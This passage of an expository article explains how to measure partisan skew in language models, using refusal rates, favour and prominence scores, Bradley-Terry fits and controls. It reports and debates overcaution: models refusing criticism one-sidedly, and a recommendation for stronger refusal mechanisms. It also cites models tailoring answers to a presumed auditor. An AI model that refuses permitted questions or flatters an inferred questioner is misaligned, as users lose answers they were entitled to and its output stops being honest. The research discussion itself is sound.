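| Positive effects | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Negative effects | 35.6% | 16.9% |

The models refused to criticize Biden's policies about twice as often as Trump's, and were somewhat less willing to praise Trump's policies than Biden's. A general reluctance to discuss politics would not explain why the difference reversed between criticism and praise. The models are older and the questions concerned policies rather than personal traits, so the figures may not apply to the plausibility test. But they show that refusals can favour one side even without a stated preference.

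#### Swapping roles in Poli-Bias

Prompts that name two entities in different roles can also reveal an asymmetry. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models descriptions of possible violations of international law. In one scenario, Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill Ukrainian civilians. A second version swaps the countries and changes nothing else. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one of the countries.

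The researchers used 16 pairs of countries in conflict or tension, and 16 control pairs that were either fictional or had no recent conflict. A refusal was one-sided if it occurred in only one version. They recorded one-sided rejections of the premise separately, for example when a model objected that the events had not happened. For the pairs in conflict or tension, four of the models had these results:

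| Model | Replies that fully refused | Pairs with a one-sided full refusal | Pairs with a one-sided premise rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% | 14.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B refused about equally often, but GPT-OSS-120B usually refused both versions, while Qwen3.5-122B often refused only one. An overall refusal rate would not show this difference.

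Even a one-sided refusal may have nothing to do with the countries, because small changes in a prompt can alter a reply. Abboud and colleagues measured this by rewording only the opening line of 100 prompts per model. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the difference between two replies from 0 to 15. For the countries in conflict or tension, the average difference was 2.54 after rewording and 3.78 after swapping the countries. Rewording alone thus had about two thirds the effect of the swap. A political test needs the same control, since a model that refuses after a harmless rewording may also refuse by chance when the names change.

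Some one-sided refusals come from knowledge about the world. If a model has learned who invaded whom, one version of a scenario will seem plausible and the other false. Abboud and colleagues tested this by telling models to assume the stated facts were accurate, which lowered the difference score for Qwen3.5-122B by 1.08 points. Moving the scenarios from the future to 2023, a year covered by the training data, raised its one-sided premise rejections from 22.3% to 27.8% of pairs. Across models and both changes, the difference score generally rose or fell with the share of one-sided rejections (correlation 0.90).

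The same could happen with politicians. A model might object to "Kennedy faced multiple legal indictments" but accept the sentence with Trump's name, because only Trump was indicted. If telling the model to accept the premise removed the difference in refusals, the model's factual knowledge would be a likely explanation for that difference.

### Refusal detectors that react to names

Researchers usually use software to find refusals among thousands of replies, and the software can itself be biased. Potter and colleagues used a detector from the security toolkit LLM Guard and noticed that it labeled replies about Trump as refusals more often than replies about Biden. To reduce this bias, they replaced the candidates' names with "A" and "B" before running the detector.

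Without this step, the detector's errors alone could have created an apparent political difference. Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about each candidate, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of the real answers about Biden and 8% of those about Trump as refusals. The measured refusal rates would then be 11.8% and 17.2%. In the example with 45 choices for D and 25 for R, mistaking five of the R choices for refusals would raise D's share from 64% to 69%.

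Hiding the name may not be enough, because other details in a reply, such as "A's border wall", can identify the person. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the names of countries, the language model GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in 45% of the pairs in active conflict. Also removing leaders, capitals and other clues reduced this to 10%.

Another useful check is to compare two independent methods of labelling refusals. Abboud and colleagues used both fixed search rules and their judge model. The two methods agreed on 96.5% of replies. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.86, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For rejected premises, they agreed on 96.4% of replies, but the corrected figure was only 0.71. Most replies do not reject the premise, so two methods can agree on nearly all of them while often disagreeing about the few that might. A political test should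 also compare error rates for each party, since a detector can have high overall agreement and still make most of its mistakes on one side.

### Refusals as missing answers

In the example with 30 refusals, D's 64% share describes only the questions that the model answered. If it would have chosen R in all 30 of the others, D's share would be 45%. If it would have chosen D in all of them, the share would be 75%. In general, with $d$ choices for D, $m$ refusals and $N$ prompts,

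$$\frac{d}{N} \le \text{D's possible share} \le \frac{d+m}{N}$$

The width of this range equals the refusal rate. Here the range includes 50%, so the answers alone do not show which politician the model would have favoured overall.

Refusals could not have produced the skew in the benchmark's American results. Even if they account for all 25 choices missing from the pooled negative totals, the Democrats' share of the accusations would be between 6.6% and 10.5%.

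Many studies leave out refused questions, which gives a single figure instead of a range. That figure is accurate only if the model's preferences on the refused questions resemble its preferences on the rest. This is doubtful when the model refuses mainly questions that contain accusations, or mainly those that contain accusations against one side.

Retrying a refused question recovers some of the missing answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's political answers change with the wording of a question and information about the user. When a prompt with a short biography of the user produced a refusal or an unreadable reply, they sent the prompt up to five more times and excluded it only if all six attempts failed.

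Giving a model several attempts at each prompt can make it seem to refuse much less often than it does. A model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time will still answer at least once in six attempts 47% of the time, although users who ask once will mostly see a refusal. For a model that refuses half of the time, the chance of at least one answer is 98%. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore report refusal rates from the first attempt, which reached 17.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

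Retrying also doesn't guarantee a balanced set of answers. Even after all the retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the biography prompts, and it failed more often when the biography described a conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the model out of that analysis. For the other models, they checked that the results held when they compared only questions that a model had answered for users of every ideology.

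Timoneda shows how wide the possible range becomes when a system refuses most questions. The audit measured how far each system's position on abortion moved towards the user's side, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each step between a strongly conservative and a strongly liberal user. Each system had 750 opportunities to answer a user who had revealed a view. The last column gives the possible values when refused answers could fall anywhere on the scale:

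| System | Refusal rate | Scored answers | Estimated shift per step | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 649 | 0.79 | 0.32 to 1.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 178 | 1.53 | −2.04 to 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 65 | 0.30 | −2.55 to 2.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0 | none | −3.00 to 3.00 |

Only GPT-5.5's range excludes zero. DeepSeek's estimate is almost twice as large, but DeepSeek answered so few questions that answers to the ones it refused could reverse the estimate's sign. Gemma's range covers the whole scale.

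Timoneda also used a method that can narrow such ranges by assuming that a change in the user's politics affects willingness to answer in only one direction. For example, a system might answer some conservatives it would have refused if they were liberals, but never the reverse. The method removes answers from the group that received more of them until both groups have the same answer rate. It removes the highest scores in one calculation and the lowest in another, which gives the two ends of the range. The shift towards the user held up for most systems, but not for Claude on abortion or Grok on Catalan independence.

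Giving refusals a middle score is a poor substitute for any of these methods. A system that refuses every question, one that always takes a moderate position, and one that alternates between agreeing with liberals and with conservatives can all average 5 out of 10.

Sometimes refusals can be treated as results rather than missing data. Someone who wants to know what users see can report that the model chose D 45% of the time, R 25% and neither 30%. The range from 45% to 75% is instead an estimate of how often the model would choose D if it always had to choose.

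### Whether a model should refuse

Nawale and colleagues view refusal as the ideal answer. Kumar and colleagues extend this view to politicians and recommend stronger refusal mechanisms for partisan comparisons and extreme claims. Their argument is most convincing for AdverQA. In their results, models linked Republicans with "systemic embezzlement" and the protection of sexual offenders. Choosing either name for such a topic attaches an invented crime to real people, which Kumar and colleagues warn could be defamatory.

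Developers increasingly treat refusal as a fault. As Timoneda notes, OpenAI's published rules for its models include the heading "No topic is off limits", and Anthropic's test of political even-handedness also measures how often models refuse. A refusal can withhold useful information, such as which politician prosecutors have indicted. Refusals can also be partisan, as when models refused more often to criticize Biden than to criticize Trump.

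Abboud and colleagues count a refusal as unequal treatment only if the model refuses for one country and not the other. This is a reasonable minimum standard for fairness, but it does not measure helpfulness. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest difference score of the seven models partly because it often refused both versions.

The best reply probably depends on the topic. A model can answer a question about indictments from the record, and it can point out that no president has ended centuries of caste divisions. For "personal integrity", it could reasonably explain that the comparison depends on which conduct matters most. A refusal rate counts refusals on all these topics the same way. Researchers could instead decide in advance which kind of reply suits each topic, then check whether the model gives that reply and keeps giving it when they change the names.

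## Turning choices into a measure of political skew

A score for political skew has to use the model's choices on both positive and negative topics. A model that picks the Democrat over the Republican on 80% of positive topics seems to lean towards Democrats if it picks the Democrat less often on negative topics, but not if it also picks the Democrat on 80% of those.

### Favour and prominence

Let $p_+$ be the share of positive topics on which a model chooses an entity, and $p_-$ the share of negative topics on which it does so, leaving out refusals. Two numbers then describe the model's choices:

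$$\text{favour} = \frac{p_+ - p_-}{2}, \qquad \text{prominence} = \frac{p_+ + p_-}{2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

Favour is high when a model chooses the entity for praise but not for blame. Prominence is high when the model chooses the entity whatever the topic.

| Case | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | Favour | Prominence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen mostly for praise | 90% | 10% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Chosen for praise and blame alike | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.30 |
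| Democrats in the benchmark's American totals | 92.6% | 6.9% | 0.43 | about 0 |

When two sides face only each other, the opponent has the same scores with the signs reversed. High prominence limits favour because neither share can exceed 100%. For example, an entity with a prominence of 0.30 can have a favour of at most 0.20. If a model nearly always picks the better-known name, its scores may therefore not reveal a preference that would show against an equally famous rival.

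Models favor some names for reasons unrelated to politics. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models which of two first names better fit a sentence, such as one about a 45th birthday. After accounting for the order of the names, all five models tended to choose the more popular name, although the effect was tiny in one. Models may similarly favor more famous politicians.

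Prominence also helps to explain the BJP's results. In AdverQA, the party had both the most positive and the most negative associations, which Kumar and colleagues call a paradox. Each Indian party appears in two of the three pairs, so the BJP had no more chances to be chosen than the others. If the three parties were chosen equally often, each would win half of its comparisons. The BJP was chosen most often, so it must have won more than half, and its prominence was positive, unless refusals changed the totals substantially.

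A party can come first for both praise and blame while the models clearly lean towards it. The BJP had 120 comparisons for each polarity across the six models. If it won 90 positive and 90 negative ones, its favour was 0. If it won 110 positive and 70 negative ones, its favour was 0.17, and it could still have led on both counts.

### Why a ratio can explode

Kumar and colleagues measured skew by dividing an entity's positive choices by its negative ones. This ratio can change enormously when the denominator is small. Suppose a model makes 108 positive and 108 negative comparisons between presidents, and picks the Democrat in 104 of the positive ones:

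| Negative comparisons in which it picks the Democrat | Ratio | Favour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 104 | 0.48 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.48 |

Between the first row and the fourth, seven answers change, the ratio grows eightfold and favour rises by about 0.03 (before rounding). The situation in the last row also occurs in practice. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose Democrats only for praise. Adding a small constant to both counts avoids dividing by zero, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. With 108 positive choices and no negative ones, adding 0.5 gives a ratio of 217, while adding 1 gives 109.

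Unlike the ratio, favour uses shares of answered topics, so random refusals don't distort it. But favour barely changes when a share rises from 98% to 99.9%, even though the model then makes exceptions 20 times less often. Log odds capture such differences and treat praise and blame symmetrically.

### Bradley-Terry strengths

Favour is easy to calculate for two sides. With several entities, a win against a popular rival may mean more than a win against an unpopular one. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this by giving each entity $i$ a positive strength $\alpha_i$. As *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains, the probability of choosing $i$ over $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

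$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j}$$

The probability of choosing $j$ is $\alpha_j/(\alpha_i + \alpha_j)$. Dividing one by the other cancels the denominators and leaves odds of $\alpha_i/\alpha_j$. Writing each strength as $\alpha_i = e^{\lambda_i}$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j$$

The model assumes that odds multiply. If party X beats Y by 2 to 1 and Y beats Z by 2 to 1, X should beat Z by 4 to 1. Software finds the party strengths that make the observed choices most probable.

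Here is an invented test in which each pair of parties meets on 30 positive and 30 negative topics:

| Pair | Positive topics | Negative topics |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X 20, Y 10 | X 24, Y 6 |
| X against Z | X 24, Z 6 | X 20, Z 10 |
| Y against Z | Y 20, Z 10 | Y 10, Z 20 |

On positive topics, strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for X, Y and Z fit perfectly. On negative topics, the strengths are 4, 1 and 2. Either set alone would be misleading, because X looks like the most admired party in the first and the most distrusted in the second. The two sets can be combined in the same way as the shares. Let $\lambda_i^+$ and $\lambda_i^-$ be the log strengths on positive and negative topics, each centred on zero. Then $f_i = (\lambda_i^+ - \lambda_i^-)/2$ is favour on the log-odds scale, and $m_i = (\lambda_i^+ + \lambda_i^-)/2$ is prominence.

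A single equation can then describe every choice:

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = (m_i - m_j) + s(f_i - f_j) + b$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a positive topic and −1 for a negative one. The slot term $b$ changes sign when $i$ comes second.

Without $b$, the fit understates preferences, just as averaging the two orders does. Liu and colleagues show that, for closely matched options, the fit recovers only about $1 - D^2$ of the true difference, where $D$ is the chance of picking the first of two equally good options minus the chance of picking the second. If a model picks the first option 90% of the time, $D = 0.8$ and the fit recovers about 36% of the true difference.

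If GPT-4o chose the Democrat in every positive comparison, the Bradley-Terry model would have no finite best-fitting strengths, because widening the gap between the parties would always improve the fit. Liu and colleagues keep their estimates finite by penalizing large values, but in such a case the penalty partly determines the size of the gap. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) points out that the Bradley-Terry model also forces contradictory preferences into a single ranking. If X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each 70% of the time, all three parties get equal strengths, as if every choice had been 50-50.

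Even a good fit gives only relative positions. For example, Kumar and colleagues report that among the benchmark's Indian leaders, more than 70% of Vajpayee's associations were positive, while both Gandhis' were mostly negative. But these two findings are partly based on the same choices, because Vajpayee was compared only with the two Gandhis, and every time a model chose him for praise, it chose him over one of them.

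### Adding ties

The basic model has no place for an answer of "both" or "equally plausible". A simple solution, used by Liu and colleagues among others, is to count a tie as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two alternatives. The Rao-Kupper model produces a tie when the difference between two entities falls below a threshold. The Davidson model adds a third outcome with its own parameter $\nu$:

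$$P(i) = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j + \nu\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j}}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j + \nu\sqrt{\alpha_i\alpha_j}}$$

When $\nu = 0$, ties never happen and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When $\nu = 1$, two equally strong parties tie a third of the time. If the strengths are instead 4 and 1, the stronger party wins 4/7 of the time, the weaker wins 1/7, and they tie 2/7. Leaving out ties, the odds are still 4 to 1. Counting each tie as half a win would give the stronger party 5/7, or odds of only 2.5 to 1, which understates the gap if Davidson's model is correct.

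In an extension by Davidson and Beaver, the slot effect changes the entities' strengths, so swapping the sentences can change the chance of a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) instead keeps that chance the same in both orders and lets the slot affect only which side wins, although this makes the statistical model harder to fit. Researchers can check which version is more realistic by counting how often the language model answers "both" in each order.

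Refusals should not be counted as ties. Davidson's formula treats a tie as evidence that two entities are close in strength, but a language model may refuse to choose because its training discourages accusations.

### Rank shift

Nawale and colleagues based their positive and negative rankings of Indian identity groups on Bradley-Terry strengths. Their rank shift score is the difference between the two:

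$$\text{rank shift}(i) = \text{negative rank}(i) - \text{positive rank}(i)$$

Rank 1 is the group that models choose most often. A group that ranks 3rd for praise and 10th for blame has a shift of +7, while a negative shift means that models associate the group more with blame. On the invented data, the scores are:

| Party | Positive choices | Negative choices | Favour | Ratio | Favour on the log-odds scale | Rank shift |
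|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 44 of 60 | 44 of 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 30 of 60 | 16 of 60 | 0.12 | 1.88 | 0.35 | +1 |
| Z | 16 of 60 | 30 of 60 | −0.12 | 0.53 | −0.35 | −1 |

All four scores show the same direction here, but rank shift doesn't show how large a difference is. If X won all 60 of its positive comparisons, its favour would rise to 0.13, but its rank shift would stay at 0 because it was already first. With only two parties, a party picked for 51% of praise and 49% of blame would get the same shift of +1 as a party picked for all praise and no blame. Rank shift is more useful for Nawale and colleagues' 24 castes than for two parties. For a political test, favour is the clearest main figure, and the Bradley-Terry version is worth adding when there are several entities or an uneven set of pairs.

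### How much 648 choices can show

The benchmark's 648 positive choices between presidents share the same few topics and leaders, so they are not 648 separate tests. If a model chooses Obama over Nixon as a "human rights defender", it will probably also choose Obama over Bush on that topic, and other models may make the same choices.

Survey researchers measure the resulting loss of information with the *design effect*, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, apply to language models. For groups of $n$ answers with a correlation of $\rho$ within each group, it is

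$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. Each of the 12 positive topics has 54 choices, so the 648 choices are worth:

| Correlation within a topic | Design effect | Equivalent independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 648 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 178 |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | 56 |
| 0.5 | 27.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 54 | 12 |

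The true correlation is unknown. If it were 0.2, a rough 95% interval for the Democrats' share of praise would be 86% to 99%, compared with 91% to 95% if all choices were independent. Both intervals are far above 50%, but with the equivalent of only 56 independent choices, a 55% share would not be a clear lead.

Repeating the same prompt adds even less. Counting all three runs would triple the total to 1,944 without adding a topic or a leader. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from one run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Money for more runs is better spent on new topics.

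#### Resampling topics and leaders

The design effect above covers only the grouping by topic. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, offers a method for data grouped in two ways, such as film ratings, which are grouped by both customer and film. A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. The ordinary version draws individual answers and ignores the groups. By Owen's formula, for the 648 choices, it would understate the variance due to differences between topics by a factor of about 59.

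Owen's method draws whole rows and columns instead. For the American presidents, a researcher could:

1. Draw 12 positive topics at random from the original 12, allowing repeats, and do the same for the negative topics.
2. Draw three Democrats from the original three and three Republicans from the original three, again allowing repeats.
3. Count each choice once for every combination of its topic and two leaders. If "administrative prowess" comes up twice, Obama once and Nixon three times, the choice between Obama and Nixon on that topic counts six times.
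4. Calculate favour, then repeat the process several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

This version groups the data in three ways, by topic, Democrat and Republican. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to such cases. No bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for data like these, but this one usually errs in the safer direction, making the interval slightly too wide.

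The interval is still only a rough guide because there are so few leaders. Drawing three Democrats with replacement from a set of three can produce only ten different combinations. Didenko and colleagues note that methods based on groups usually need about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20, tests designed to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

A simpler check is to remove one leader or topic at a time. For the American result, the published totals show that whichever president is removed, Democrats would still have at least 89% of the praise and at most 11% of the blame, which gives a favour of at least 0.39.

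None of these methods shows that the result applies to other politicians. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) discusses the *fixed-effect fallacy*, in which researchers assume that a reliable result for the items they chose also holds for items they did not test. Kumar and colleagues chose well-known presidents instead of drawing politicians at random, so the benchmark supports a claim about these six presidents much better than one about Democrats and Republicans in general.

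### What agreement between models adds

All six models favoured the Democratic presidents, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because models learn from overlapping text and often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another, about double the baseline or more. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors.

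Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a group of models is worth. For $n$ models whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Five open models, each used with two prompts, made ten judges with a correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Treating every vote as independent also led to overconfident conclusions. In one set of simulated comparisons, 79% showed a significant difference when each vote counted separately, but only 52% did when each question counted once.

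These figures concern errors on questions with agreed answers, so they are only a rough guide to political pairs. They suggest that six models may provide about as much independent evidence as two. Agreement among the models shows that the skew isn't peculiar to one developer and that switching chatbots probably wouldn't remove it. The association they share could still be inaccurate, and testing more models on the same 12 topics doesn't make the topics more representative.

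### Controls that give a score its scale

A favour of 0.43 is close to the maximum of 0.5, but a favour of 0.10 is harder to interpret. It might be a small partisan skew or typical of any two names. Control comparisons show how large a score to expect when party makes no difference.

#### Two politicians of the same party

Models may associate Obama with more praise than Biden, or Bush with more praise than Nixon. If two presidents from the same party typically differ by 0.35, individual reputations could explain much of a 0.43 gap between parties. Party is a more likely explanation if two presidents from the same party typically differ by only 0.10.

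Same-party pairs have no natural direction, so a researcher has to average the absolute values of their scores. This makes chance differences look like favour. With 12 topics of each polarity, a model that answered at random would average an absolute favour of about 0.08 per pair. The comparison between parties must therefore use absolute values and the same number of topics per pair. The benchmark contains no same-party pairs of American presidents, but adding all six would take only 144 more prompts per dataset.

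#### Invented names

Names can affect a model's answers even when they don't refer to anyone in particular. Bhetwal and colleagues found that their models generally preferred names that sounded female and names more common in the 1980s than in the 2010s. Comparing two invented politicians, who have no public record, shows how much preference such cues can produce on their own.

Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, used this control on a large scale. They inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. The answer should have depended only on the sentence, but it often changed with the name. When they replaced each politician with an invented one of the same gender, birth year and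 country, the answers became more consistent, which suggests that they had partly reflected what the models had learned about the real people. Some inconsistency remained, which a researcher using only real names would have mistaken for political bias.

#### Rewording without changing the names

Models also change their answers when the wording of a prompt changes. Poli-Bias controlled for this by rewording its opening lines. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a control can matter. When the researchers changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was probably sensitivity to any edit.

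The rewording should change about as much text as the change of name does, because larger rewordings can change more answers. On one task, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens altered by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%. Repeating an identical prompt does not give an adequate baseline. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the random variation between runs, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with the effect of paraphrasing.

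In a political test, rewording a sentence could include changing how a name is written, such as "John F. Kennedy" to "John F Kennedy". *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) found that adding or removing the dots in the statistician R.A. Fisher's name could make an ordinary statistical test report a difference in a model's answers. The paper proposes a test that reports a difference only if the difference is larger than such irrelevant changes can explain.

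Rewording matters most for measures that count changes in any direction, such as the flip rate. Favour is less vulnerable because random changes raise it on some topics and lower it on others. It can also reveal a small but consistent effect that a flip rate would miss. Yang and colleagues found one when they asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described professors or nurses. Changing a biography from male to female changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but it lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. To check whether a political result depends on wording, a researcher can calculate favour separately for "makes more sense", "is more plausible" and "is more likely to be true". If a party scores 0.05 with one wording and −0.04 with another, the model has no clear lean towards it.

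## When a skew is knowledge and when it is bias

A large and stable skew is not enough to show bias, because the model may have chosen correctly. The argument from skew to bias has several steps:

1. The two sentences differ only in the name.
2. Nothing else in the prompt supports either sentence.
3. The model's choice therefore shows an association, learned in training, between the name and the topic.
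4. The association is unwarranted.
5. The model is therefore biased.

In UnQover, Li and colleagues relied on an early version of this argument when they treated any consistent preference between two people as a stereotype. But they also required that favouring either person be unfair and not a matter of common knowledge. Gerald and Jennifer meet that requirement because nobody knows anything about them, but presidents don't because much about them is common knowledge.

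### Whether the choice shows an association

A president's name identifies his era as well as his party. One AdverQA topic describes a leader who declares war over a social media dispute. Kennedy died in 1963 and Nixon left office in 1974, before social media existed, so a model that picks Trump over Kennedy, or Obama over Nixon, may simply be using dates.

The prompt may also suggest which answer the user wants. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* asked six models to state which answer the person asking hoped to hear, then give their own, on 30 questions where Democrats and Republicans differ most. When given no information about the person, the models guessed that the person wanted the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. When asked who the person probably was, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in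 94% of replies, often because of the multiple-choice format.

In the main experiment, introducing the user as a conservative Republican cut the share of questions on which the models' answers were closer to Democrats' from 70–77% to 14–43%. These were survey questions, not sentence pairs, and a model's report of what a user wants may not be what drives its answer. Still, a pair of nearly identical sentences about politicians also looks like a research test, so some of the skew could come from the model tailoring its answers to a presumed researcher. Asking about the same pairs with the user introduced as a Republican and then as a Democrat would show how much.

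Even without such hints, a choice may not reflect what the model has learned about the topic. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The models' own figures gave the right order more often than their direct choices did. Three cues influenced the choices: the order of the names, how popular each name was, and how closely it was associated with words such as "longest". For the smallest models, these cues predicted the choices better than the models' figures did. Larger models relied more on their figures, and reasoning in writing helped models of every size.

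Popularity can't explain the American results, because the choices reversed between praise and blame, but word associations might. A president's name can appear near "scandal" because he caused one, or because his opponents kept accusing him of one.

Kumar and colleagues conclude from the high bias rates in both datasets that the associations are "embedded rather than prompt-dependent". But those rates count answers without recording which way they lean, and both datasets used the same question format. It would be better to test whether the skew persists when the question and the user change.

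### Three meanings of "makes more sense"

Whether an association is unwarranted depends on what the question asks. "Makes more sense" can mean that a sentence is likelier to be true, that it fits what people say, or that the speaker finds it more believable. For some topics these meanings give different answers:

| Topic, with Trump and Obama as the names | Likelier to be true | Closer to what people say | More believable to the speaker |
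|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple legal indictments" | Trump, from court records | Trump | Trump, if the speaker knows the record |
| "Personal integrity" | No agreed measure | Depends on which people | Depends on the speaker's values |
| Rigging a national election and murdering voters | No evidence for either | Whichever one opponents accuse of something similar | Probably neither |

Accuracy is the standard only under the first meaning. Under the second, a model's answer could accurately reflect an unfair reputation. Under the third, its answer on "personal integrity" is close to a political opinion, like an answer to a questionnaire.

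A careful person would readily name someone only for the indictments. If forced to choose on the other two topics, they might still pick a name, but would add that they had little reason for the choice.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, turned this kind of care into a standard for answers about party positions. A model should express only as much certainty as the evidence supports, and point out when evidence is missing. They gave three models documents with the relevant passage removed. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually pointed out the gap but often answered from memory anyway. Of these answers from memory, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position. They fail the *Polistemics* standard because they go beyond the evidence supplied, but they also show that a model can favour one answer without support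 in the prompt and be correct.

### Base rates among six presidents

When Kumar and colleagues published their benchmark in 2025, prosecutors had indicted Trump in four criminal cases and had never indicted any of the other five presidents. "Multiple legal indictments" therefore has a correct answer in the three pairs that include Trump. In the other six pairs, which set Nixon or Bush against a Democrat, neither sentence is true. Nixon is a borderline case because a grand jury named him as an unindicted co-conspirator in the Watergate scandal, but Bush is not. A preference for Bush over Obama on this topic cannot come from court records, so results for individual pairs would help distinguish knowledge from bias, but the paper doesn't give them.

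Topics with a clear record explain little of the total skew. Suppose the pooled American totals come from NeutQA, and every model chose the Republican on "multiple legal indictments" and "involvement in political scandals". Those two topics would account for 108 of the Republicans' 580 negative associations. Without them, Democrats would still have only 43 of the two parties' remaining 515 negative associations, about 8%.

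Most of the other topics, such as "failure to inspire", are matters of judgment. A defender of the models could argue that these Republicans have worse records. Nixon resigned, and the House of Representatives impeached Trump twice. With only three presidents on each side, there is no reason to expect an even split.

The uniformity of the choices weakens this defence. Republicans won only 48 positive choices, and a majority on one topic takes 28, so they can have won at most one of the 12 positive topics. Real records are more varied. Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, and Kennedy's extramarital affairs are relevant to "questionable morals". The lack of such variation in the choices suggests that they reflected a general impression of each president on nearly every topic. That impression may have some basis in fact, but using it to judge "administrative prowess"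 is different from using facts about how well each president ran his administration.

### Whether invented acts remove the facts

AdverQA might seem to solve the problem of base rates. No American president has murdered voters to rig an election, so the historical record gives no reason to choose one name over another. On this view, a consistent preference for one name must come from prejudice.

A model can pick one sentence as more plausible without treating either as true. A person forced to choose would look for the closest match in the public record. In 2023, federal prosecutors charged Trump with conspiring to overturn the 2020 election, a case they dropped after he won in 2024. Someone who picks Trump over Obama in a pair of sentences about election rigging may be extrapolating from that charge.

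Extrapolation can explain the direction of some choices but not all of them. It is hard to see what in the record would make Bush more likely than Kennedy to have embezzled disaster relief funds. The extrapolation can also go too far, since a charge of trying to overturn an election is little evidence of who would murder voters. Offering "neither" as an answer would help, because a model that uses the record only to break a tie should usually choose it, while a model that rates one accusation as believable should keep naming the same president.

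### How a comparison loses size

Suppose a model puts the chance that an accusation is true at 1.1% for the Republican and 1.0% for the Democrat. If it always picks the likelier sentence, it picks the one about the Republican, just as it would if the chances were 90% and 10%. Over 100 such topics, it would pick the Republican every time. A skew of 93% therefore doesn't show that the model's estimates for the two sides differ greatly, because it could come from small differences that nearly always point the same way.

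The comparison preserves some information if the model chooses in proportion to its estimates. The model would then pick the Republican 52% of the time when its estimates are 1.1% and 1.0%, and 90% of the time when they are 90% and 10%. But it would also pick the Republican 90% of the time at 0.9% and 0.1%, when both accusations are almost certainly false. The comparison therefore preserves at most the ratio between the estimates, not how high they are. Li and colleagues avoided a similar problem in UnQover by using raw scores. Scaling scores of 0.01 and 0.1 to add up to 1 would turn them into about 0.09 and 0.91, which would make a model with little confidence in either answer look extremely biased.

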